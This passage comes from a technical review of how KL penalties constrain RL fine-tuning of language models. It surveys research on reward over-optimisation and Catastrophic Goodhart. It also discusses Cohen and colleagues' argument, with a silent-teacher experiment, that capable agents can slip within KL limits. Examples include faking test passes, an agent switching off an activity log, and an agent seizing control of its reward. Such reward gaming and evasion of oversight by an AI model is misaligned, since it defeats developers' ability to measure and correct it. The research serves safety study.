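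### Inside the reward or inside the loss

Two runs with the same β can restrain a model very differently, depending on how the code applies the penalty.

In PPO, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token. The algorithm maximises the total reward over a response, so the penalties add up across its tokens. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.02, the penalty totals 0.2 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 2 for one of 10,000, which is more than the typical reward for a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this can discourage long responses, which is a drawback when the aim is to teach a model to reason at length.

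GRPO adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss that training minimises, rather than to the reward as PPO does. In the usual implementation, this term is averaged over tokens, so unlike PPO's penalty it does not grow with response length. The same penalty coefficient β therefore restrains long responses much less in GRPO than in PPO.

### Three ways to estimate the divergence

The code must also estimate the KL divergence from sampled text, because it cannot sum over all possible responses. If d is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the three common estimators are

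k1 = −log d

k2 = ½ (log d)²

k3 = d − 1 − log d

Both k1 and k3 measure KL(policy ‖ reference) correctly on average, and k3 often varies less between samples. GRPO uses k3 for that reason, despite the biased gradient described in the previous section. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradients of all three estimators.

The next table applies their formulas to a single token. Each number, multiplied by β, is how strongly the penalty pushes the token's probability down, or up if the number is negative.

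| Form of the penalty | Token 100 times as probable as under the reference | Equally probable | One hundredth as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 4.6 | 0 | −4.6 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.99 | 0 | −99 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the true gradient of the KL divergence when the samples come from the current policy. The further a token's probability rises above its reference value, the harder the penalty pushes it back down.

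With k3 in the loss, the KL penalty's push against a token's rise never exceeds β, however far the token has risen. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one half, the true gradient pushes back with 13.1β, while k3 pushes back with about β. At β = 0.001, k3's push is a thousandth of the push from an advantage of 1. This weak restraint may be why Mistral saw its policies diverge under GRPO regardless of the penalty.

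By contrast, k3 pushes too hard on tokens that have become much rarer than under the reference. These tokens are seldom sampled, but when one is, the resulting update can be enormous. DeepSeek found that these updates add noise and destabilise training. For V3.2 it multiplied k3 by the probability ratio between the current and old policies before taking the gradient, which makes the gradient unbiased. The correction also restores the full push against tokens that have become more common, so a given β should now restrain new behaviour more than it did in R1.

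The last row is the most extreme case. The reference probability disappears when we differentiate k1, so every sampled token gets the same push. These pushes average to zero because probabilities must sum to 1. A developer could therefore set a large β and see a correct KL measurement even though the penalty isn't restraining the policy.

Liu and colleagues also note that a penalty in the loss needs a further correction when training takes several gradient steps on one batch, because the samples then come from an older policy. Implementations commonly omit this correction.

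### Replacing the reference during training

An effective KL penalty can also slow learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss as training progressed, and the updates shrank. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser. ProRL, a method for prolonged RL training, uses the same resets. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, ordinary RLVR with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL term comes to dominate the loss.

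This seems to conflict with Mistral's experience, in which the penalty barely restrained the policy. The choice of estimator could explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues report that ProRL uses k2, whose gradient keeps growing as the policy moves away from the reference model. But the survey gives the k3 gradient for ProRL, so this explanation is uncertain. The runs may also have differed in β or reward size.

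After the reference policy is reset, the penalty limits only the change since that reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty before each reset, the policy after i periods is the one that a fixed reference would have produced with a coefficient of β / i. The per-update penalties in the section on trust regions add up in the same way.

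Resetting the reference even once can greatly weaken the limit. Suppose a behaviour has a reference probability of one in a million and earns one extra unit of reward. At β = 0.1, a fixed reference holds it to about 2% however long training lasts. With one reset, the second period can raise it to 99.8%. The penalty still slows the behaviour's growth, which has to happen over both periods, but no longer keeps it rare.

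R1-Zero trained for 26 periods of 400 steps. If every period had reached its optimum, the final KL coefficient relative to the pretrained model would have been about 0.00004. Periods that short probably did not reach their optimum, so the number of steps and the learning rate limited R1-Zero more than the penalty did.

Resetting the reference model differs somewhat from weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization* compared resets, in RLHF, with a fixed reference whose penalty coefficient fell to β / i in period i. Resets gave better results, even though both methods have the same optimum in theory. The suggested reason is that each new reference keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model had proved accurate, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model lets the policy move away in any direction. A recent reference can therefore affect the route training takes without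 limiting how far it goes.

Resetting the reference model also returns the measured divergence to zero, so a developer who records only the penalty term will see a series of small departures. Measuring the total divergence from the original model requires keeping a copy of it.

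## How far trained models move from where they started

Researchers can measure how far training moved a model, whatever limits were applied, by comparing the finished model with a saved copy of its starting point. They have compared the two models' outputs, their weights and the range of problems each can solve. RL often moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, even with no KL penalty. This seems to be largely because RL trains the model on its own responses.

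### Old skills after new training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models new tasks by RL and by SFT, then measured how much of their earlier ability the models kept. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. SFT used the same prompts with supplied answers, which for maths and chemistry came from stronger language models.

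To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and forgetting. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT models that reached similar performance forgot substantially more, most of all in maths.

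Clipping and KL penalties can explain little of this. The language-model runs used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0 and took only one or two gradient steps per batch, so clipping could have had only a small effect. The robot run used REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, also without a KL penalty. A lower learning rate for RL isn't an obvious explanation either, because the ranges tried on the language models overlapped (0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL and 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT).

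### What predicts forgetting

Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, KL(start ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting under either method. They studied this relationship most closely on a toy task, ParityMNIST, in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on those pictures.

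Many policies solve this task perfectly, because any digit of the right parity counts as correct. Pretraining had used random labels of the right parity, so a network that learned them well would give each even digit a probability of about 20% on an image of a 4. Moving probability from one even digit to another would not increase the RL reward. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which pulls the network towards a policy with a KL(trained ‖ start) of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, without making it more accurate.

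A quadratic function of the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting for a three-layer network on ParityMNIST, a toy task, and 71% for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the greater scatter in the language-model results to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

The direction of the divergence matters for the claim about weak goals. KL(start ‖ trained) rises sharply when training removes old behaviour but very little when it adds new behaviour (see the discussion of GRPO's penalty). A low value is therefore good evidence that a model has kept its old skills, but the model may still have acquired a new disposition.

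They also worked out, for each image, the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting network's. This "oracle" is the starting policy restricted to correct labels, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A network trained by SFT on labels drawn from the oracle forgot even less than one trained by RL. The oracle test covered only ParityMNIST, but the result suggests that SFT can preserve old skills as well as RL can if its examples stay close to what the model would have done.

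### Learning from one's own responses

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the smaller movement. It trains on the model's own responses, and it pushes down the bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training with four objectives on the chemistry task:

| | Only reinforces good responses | Also pushes down bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
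| Supplied responses | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers. SimPO raises the probability of a supplied good answer relative to a supplied bad one. Both on-policy methods kept more of the old skills than SFT and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. SimPO behaved like SFT, so pushing down bad answers did not cause the difference.

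A single-token calculation shows why the source of the responses matters so much. If a supplied example contains a token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, SFT pushes the token's log-odds up with a gradient of almost 1 each time it processes the example. On-policy training has to sample the token first, which happens about once in a million attempts, so with an advantage of 1 the average push is a million times weaker.

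### Does RL find the closest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that on-policy RL converges on the policy closest to the starting model among those that solve the task. When rewards are 0 or 1, discarding the wrong responses gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the current policy. A policy-gradient step then moves the model towards that distribution. Repeating these two steps makes the policy converge on the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(policy ‖ start).

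The proof assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. It also assumes that one of them is always correct and that the model fits each filtered distribution almost completely before the next step. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee anything about a real training run.

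Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reach a different answer for training without a KL penalty. In their model, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategy was most probable at the start. The difference comes from taking small gradient steps instead of fitting each filtered distribution completely. If every response has its own adjustable score, the log-odds between two correct responses a and b change at a rate proportional to

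(π(a) − π(b)) × (1 − success rate)

The correct response that starts with more probability therefore increases its lead. Suppose correct responses a and b start at 20% and 10%, and a single wrong response starts at 70%. The closest always-correct policy would keep the two-to-one odds between a and b, at a distance of 1.20 nats from the start. Following the exact gradient until the success rate reaches 99% gives a about 93% of the probability on correct answers. In the limit, a has all the probability, at a distance of 1.61 nats. On-policy training stays fairly close to the start in this example, but it doesn't find the closest solution.

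RL doesn't always preserve the skills a model already has. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. In their account, training strengthens the strategies that the maths problems reward, and a model gets worse at another task if those strategies displace the ones it needs.

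### How many weights change

Most of a model's stored weights are often unchanged after RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL. They found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed, counting any difference up to 0.00001 as no change. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. After more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

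Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether an explicit limit kept most weights from changing. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. They also found that gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's overall size, had little effect. PPO clips probability ratios instead, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of PPO clipping.

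The source of the training data had a far larger effect. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, left about 7% unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own, but 81.4% when the model had first been through SFT on similar data. These comparisons used different models, but they agree with the four-way experiment.

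In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement with a test that detects any change in a weight's stored value. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

### What "unchanged" means

Part of this result is due to rounding. Training software commonly stores weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart. The usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate for RL is 0.000001. A weight near 0.02 would therefore need about 60 steps in the same direction to cross half the gap and round to the next stored value.

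When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers instead, performance was identical and no weights stayed unchanged. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the previously unchanged weights changed. An "unchanged" weight is therefore often one that moved too little for the number format to record. Developers also choose the learning rate, and they often use very different values for RL and SFT, which can account for some of the gap between the two in published models.

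Rounding doesn't explain which weights RL visibly changes, but the structure left by pretraining evidently influences where those changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For a typical pair of runs, about 58% of the weights that either run changed in one layer were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. When they rotated some of a model's weight matrices in a way that preserved its outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to the chance level.

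Their explanation begins with a KL bound on a single update. A policy-gradient step moves the model towards a reweighted version of its current policy. If this target is K nats away, a sufficiently small step moves the model by at most about K nats, which in turn limits the change in the weights:

size of the weight change ≤ about √(2K / μ)

Here μ is the policy's lowest sensitivity to changes in the weights being updated. Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to runs with β = 0, where clipping also keeps the divergence small if the steps are small.

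The bound is informative only if the target is close. When 10% of responses succeed, the filtered target is 2.3 nats away, 230 times TRPO's budget for an update. The argument also covers only one step at a time, and small steps can add up. Of five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, three had 45.5% to 53.8% of their weights unchanged. The other two, trained with ProRL, the method for prolonged training, had 38.4% and 36.3% unchanged. The ProRL runs were longer but also used more varied data, so length may not fully explain the difference.

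### Why a few weights can matter a great deal

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the model with the smallest share of changed weights still had about 2.5 billion that changed, or 8.3% of the total. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changed weights were spread across nearly all of a network's matrices and that the updates had almost full rank, meaning they were not confined to a few directions. R1-Zero learned to write long chains of reasoning while most of its stored weights stayed the same.

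Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed at least as well as those from the first runs and had almost identical weights. Training a small part of the network was therefore enough to reproduce what RL had added.

How far a model's weights move is generally a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. On ParityMNIST, three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variance in forgetting, far less than the KL divergence did. A small change can reverse a decision if it affects the weights that strongly influence that decision, while a large change to other weights may have no visible effect.

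### Whether RLVR goes beyond the base model

Another way to measure movement is to ask whether the trained model can do anything that its starting model could not. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 averaged over a set of problems is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at large k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all, given many attempts.

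*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards with their starting models on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

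Further training widened the gap in their experiments. The table shows results on held-out maths problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and that the starting model limits what the trained model can solve. They checked that the starting model wasn't just guessing, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school maths questions it solved.

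Their evidence from two AIME problems is weaker. They found that the starting model gave the trained model's responses high average probability per token, but a long response could include a decisive step that the starting model would almost never take and still have a high average.

Yue and colleagues trained the models in the table without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the decline. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. This single comparison runs against the idea that the penalty preserves the starting model's variety. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 raised pass@128 slightly.

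ProRL is the main counterexample. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model on pass@k even at large k. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports the objection that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before the models had explored enough. But pass@256 fell throughout Yue and colleagues' 450 steps, so more training doesn't help in every setting. ProRL's wider mix of tasks may matter as much as the length of its training. ProRL also reset its reference model repeatedly, so the KL penalty never kept the trained model near the original.

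### The newest results

Experiments from 2026 suggest that both sides are right, but about different problems. Cheng and colleagues found that maths training usually lowered pass@1024 on maths benchmarks. On BoxNet, a planning task their Qwen model could rarely solve, the same training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

A rise like this doesn't require a new ability. If training raises a problem's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 500, pass@1024 goes from 10% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

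They also compared the Qwen model's strategies on 240 questions before and after RL, sampling 16 responses per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the starting model's 16 responses to that question. On one coding problem, all 16 of the starting model's responses compared pairs directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a binary search. Some of these strategies were probably just rare before RL, since a strategy used 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

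*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why gains at large k are easy to miss. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot expand what the model can solve, but still concentrates probability on a few solutions. In the paper's runs, which had no KL penalty, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

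Chen and colleagues then looked at the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved some of them, but it no longer solved a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Part of this could be due to chance, because a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

Their next experiment, which is stronger evidence, updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO makes no reward-based update on such problems, since every response's reward equals the group's average, so they used a version that lowers the probability of all eight responses. That probability has to go to other responses, including some correct ones that the model has never sampled in training. On-policy RL can therefore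 strengthen a behaviour without first sampling it, though far less directly than by rewarding a success.

### When the implicit limit weakens

Training a model on its own responses restrains it, because a behaviour it almost never shows gets almost no direct reinforcement. This restraint depends on what the current model does, so it shifts as the model changes. Like a trust region, it does not stay tied to the starting model.

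Long training can therefore reach behaviours that were too rare to learn at first. Suppose one response in a thousand uses some method, and one in a thousand of those goes on to a further step. The full sequence occurs in one response in a million, or about once every 244 batches of 4,096 responses. If reward raises use of the method to 90% of responses, the full sequence appears about 3.7 times per batch, often enough for training to reinforce the further step directly.

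*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a similar effect in long chains of reasoning, where the success rates of the steps multiply. If each step of a ten-step solution succeeds half the time, the solution works about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it works 35% of the time. The model already got each step right often, so sampling did little to delay the improvement.

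Drawing more responses per prompt also weakens the limit. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 responses and a 9.5% chance among 1,000. *BroRL* (2025) treats the number of responses as a separate way to scale up RL, and proves that drawing more reduces a harmful effect of each update on responses the model did not draw.

Developers can also introduce behaviour from outside the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without such exploration mainly reweights what the model already samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this limit with a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, followed by RL to consolidate what the model has learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek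 models. Once the guidance has made a new pattern common enough to sample, on-policy training reinforces it like any other.

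## Whether staying close prevents exploitation of a flawed reward

Developers added the KL penalty to RLHF largely because reward models are sometimes wrong. A reward model learns from people's judgements of ordinary responses, so its scores should be most accurate on similar responses. If the policy stays near its starting model, it should rarely produce a response whose score is badly wrong.

### The over-optimisation curve

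Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known test of this idea in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human judgements are expensive. They had it label pairs of responses and fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to those labels. After training policies on a proxy, they scored the results with the gold model.

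If d is the square root of KL(policy ‖ start), the change in gold score under RL was close to

d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The score rises at first, peaks when log d = a/b − 1, and is back at its starting value when log d = a/b. Between those two points d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows about 7.4-fold. If the gold score peaks at 20 nats, for example, the whole gain is gone by about 148 nats. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it gives no sign that the peak has passed.

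Gao and colleagues ran their main RL experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, policies reached higher proxy scores at a given divergence, but their gold scores at that divergence didn't change. A larger coefficient made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run sooner would have. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty can limit exploitation, but it doesn't improve the policy's responses at a given divergence.

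In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared KL-penalized runs with and without resets of the reference model. After 1,200 steps, both had roughly similar proxy scores, but the runs with resets had significantly higher true reward. This suggests that the path a policy takes during training matters as well as how far it moves.

### Rare, extreme errors in the reward

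*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. It shows that what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors on the reference model's responses.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference model.

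Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and errors are unrelated to quality. A policy could match the reference except for giving a total probability of 10/t to responses with errors above t. Each of those responses scores more than t too high, so the average reward rises by about 10 or more while the average quality stays the same. The last column shows the same calculation for a light-tailed error, whose chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ.

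| Error threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

When the reward errors have a heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the errors become rarer and more extreme. The constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is then infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum, whatever the penalty coefficient.

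If the reward has a light-tailed distribution, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β, the weight on the KL penalty, falls towards zero.

The policy in the second row behaves exactly like the reference in 99.99% of its responses, and its true value is as good as the reference's. The failure is "catastrophic" only in the sense that training added nothing while the measured reward rose sharply. This doesn't directly undermine the claim that RL leaves pretrained dispositions mostly intact.

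Kwa and colleagues also point out that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might find others that improve true value. They consider failure more likely if a developer caps the KL divergence or holds it at a target by repeatedly adjusting the coefficient. Under a cap, the policy can still raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and giving up quality to do so lowers its reward only slightly.

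This kind of failure is also hard to reach by sampling. The reference model would write a response from the table's second row about once in 10 billion attempts, or once in 2.4 million batches of 4,096 responses. A reward with a fixed maximum also rules out the heavy-tailed case, so the theorem doesn't apply to a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model can still exploit such a grader by finding bad responses that pass.

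### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They did no RL, so there was no KL coefficient.

Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores for random tokens were both close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were also light-tailed. The Llama texts are the better test because a chat model is a more realistic reference than a random generator.

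Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail of the reward distribution, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and raise its average reward by only about 0.02.

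These results make the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for these two models. The more optimistic theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which the results don't establish and which Kwa and colleagues think is false of real reward models. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to confident answers may make its largest errors on confident wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

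### A reference model that imitates people

The reference model itself may also be a poor guide. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider a reference that has learned to predict a trusted person's actions. Their title paraphrases the instruction that a KL penalty is supposed to enforce. They argue that it fails for a sufficiently capable agent, from four premises:

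1. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't be sure what the person would do, so it must leave some probability on actions that the person would never take.
2. An RL agent can amplify that probability at a low cost in KL divergence.
3. Policies that get nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A good predictor is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

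The problem starts with the direction of the KL divergence. Training a model to imitate a person keeps KL(person ‖ model) small, while the RL penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ model) small. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the policy can be far from the person even when both divergences are small.

Suppose a trusted person never fakes a test pass, while a model that imitates the person fakes one 1% of the time. KL(person ‖ model) is only 0.01 nats. If a trained policy also fakes passes 1% of the time, KL(policy ‖ model) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

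### Why more data helps so little

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. It gives every program that could generate the data a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts what happens.

For any program that imitates the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs, then switches to a policy with nearly the maximum reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits of code, the second program starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Until E happens, no data can change that ratio, because both programs make identical predictions.

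When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least 2^−Δ. An agent that adopts this policy departs from the predictor by at most Δ × ln 2 nats in total over all its remaining actions, however many there are. If the switch takes 20 bits, this bound is 13.9 nats. A limit that looks strict when averaged over a long lifetime may easily allow this departure.

More demonstrations help only because an event that has already happened in the data can no longer serve as E, and the next candidate may take more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the largest safe KL limit can rise only extremely slowly with the amount of data. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road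 conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote the student's lines, and an RL agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

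They first tried PPO with an ordinary per-token KL penalty relative to the base model, but couldn't find a suitable coefficient. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty became negligible, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy network that enforces a hard cap on the total KL divergence in each episode. They trained three agents with a cap of 20 nats and four with a cap of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

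The agents learned to leave their turns empty. An empty line from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many fit in an episode. An agent with a KL budget of 20 nats used much of it at the start to establish the pattern. After that, empty turns added almost no KL divergence because the base model continued the pattern by itself. Agents with 10 nats did this less reliably.

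GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. When episodes were longer but the total cap stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter episodes with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

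These caps are tight by the standards of early RLHF, where Anthropic's policies typically stayed within 100 nats of their reference. But a policy capped at 10 nats can still make a behaviour almost certain if the reference shows it more than once in 22,000 episodes (see the section on the KL penalty). Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher in real conversations would keep silent even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict. They did not measure this in the data, so it is a guess.

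### How far the theorem reaches

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so no real model implements it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard Solomonoff induction as the limit of increasingly careful and open-minded prediction. If the problem exists at that limit, improving the predictor won't remove it.

The experiment supports some premises more than others. It shows an agent amplifying a simple behaviour that a predictor had left possible, with most of the penalty coming at the start. It doesn't test the premise that high-reward policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event.

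A larger gap is that the theorem proves a dangerous policy exists within the KL limit, not that RL will find it. If an event has never occurred, training can't have rewarded any behaviour that follows it, so an agent could respond to the event by seizing control of its reward only if it had already learned to pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. The theorem shows that a KL limit wouldn't stop an agent with that goal, but not how the agent would acquire it.

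The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference, a predictor that considers several plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations put the chance of cheating at 0%, 2% and 5%, and the chance of honest work at 100%, 98% and 95%. The pessimistic predictor gives cheating 0% and honest work 95%, and asks a person for help the remaining 5% of the time.

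If the set includes the true explanation, the pessimistic predictor never gives an action more probability than the person does, so every policy within a given KL limit of the predictor is also within that limit of the person's policy. Cohen and colleagues change the principle to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor for a language model, so they could not test the remedy. The remedy might also prevent useful behaviour that no person has shown.

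They don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise expected reward become more probable, even if the reference is the trusted person. KL divergence at least becomes infinite when a policy does something the reference never would.

### Penalising changes in outcomes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) that developers should stop measuring closeness by the actions two policies choose, and instead penalize differences in the situations the policies bring about.

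Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on a computer and can switch off the activity log halfway through. The reference agent does this in 1% of runs and the trained agent in all of them. If the two otherwise act identically, the divergence in actions is 4.6 nats in total but only 0.0046 nats per action. The trained agent spends half its time with the log off, compared with 0.5% for the reference, so the divergence measured over the states of the log is about 2 nats. The change would therefore add very little to a penalty averaged over actions but much more to a penalty on states.

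The advantage is smaller if the action penalty uses the total, which is already 4.6 nats. But penalizing the total also penalizes harmless changes, such as the agent rewording its comments, that would not affect a penalty on the state of the log. The difficulty is deciding which states to track. When a language model only writes text, the text is the state. The KL divergence between complete responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, so moving the KL penalty from tokens to whole texts changes nothing.

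Kwa and colleagues point out that their result about heavy tails also applies to a KL penalty on states. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the χ² divergence instead, which averages the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the χ² divergence stays at about 100 in all three rows while the KL divergence falls towards zero. More generally, the change in the average error is at most the square root of the χ² divergence times the error's standard deviation under the reference. This guarantee fails only if that standard deviation is infinite.

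### When a tighter limit helps

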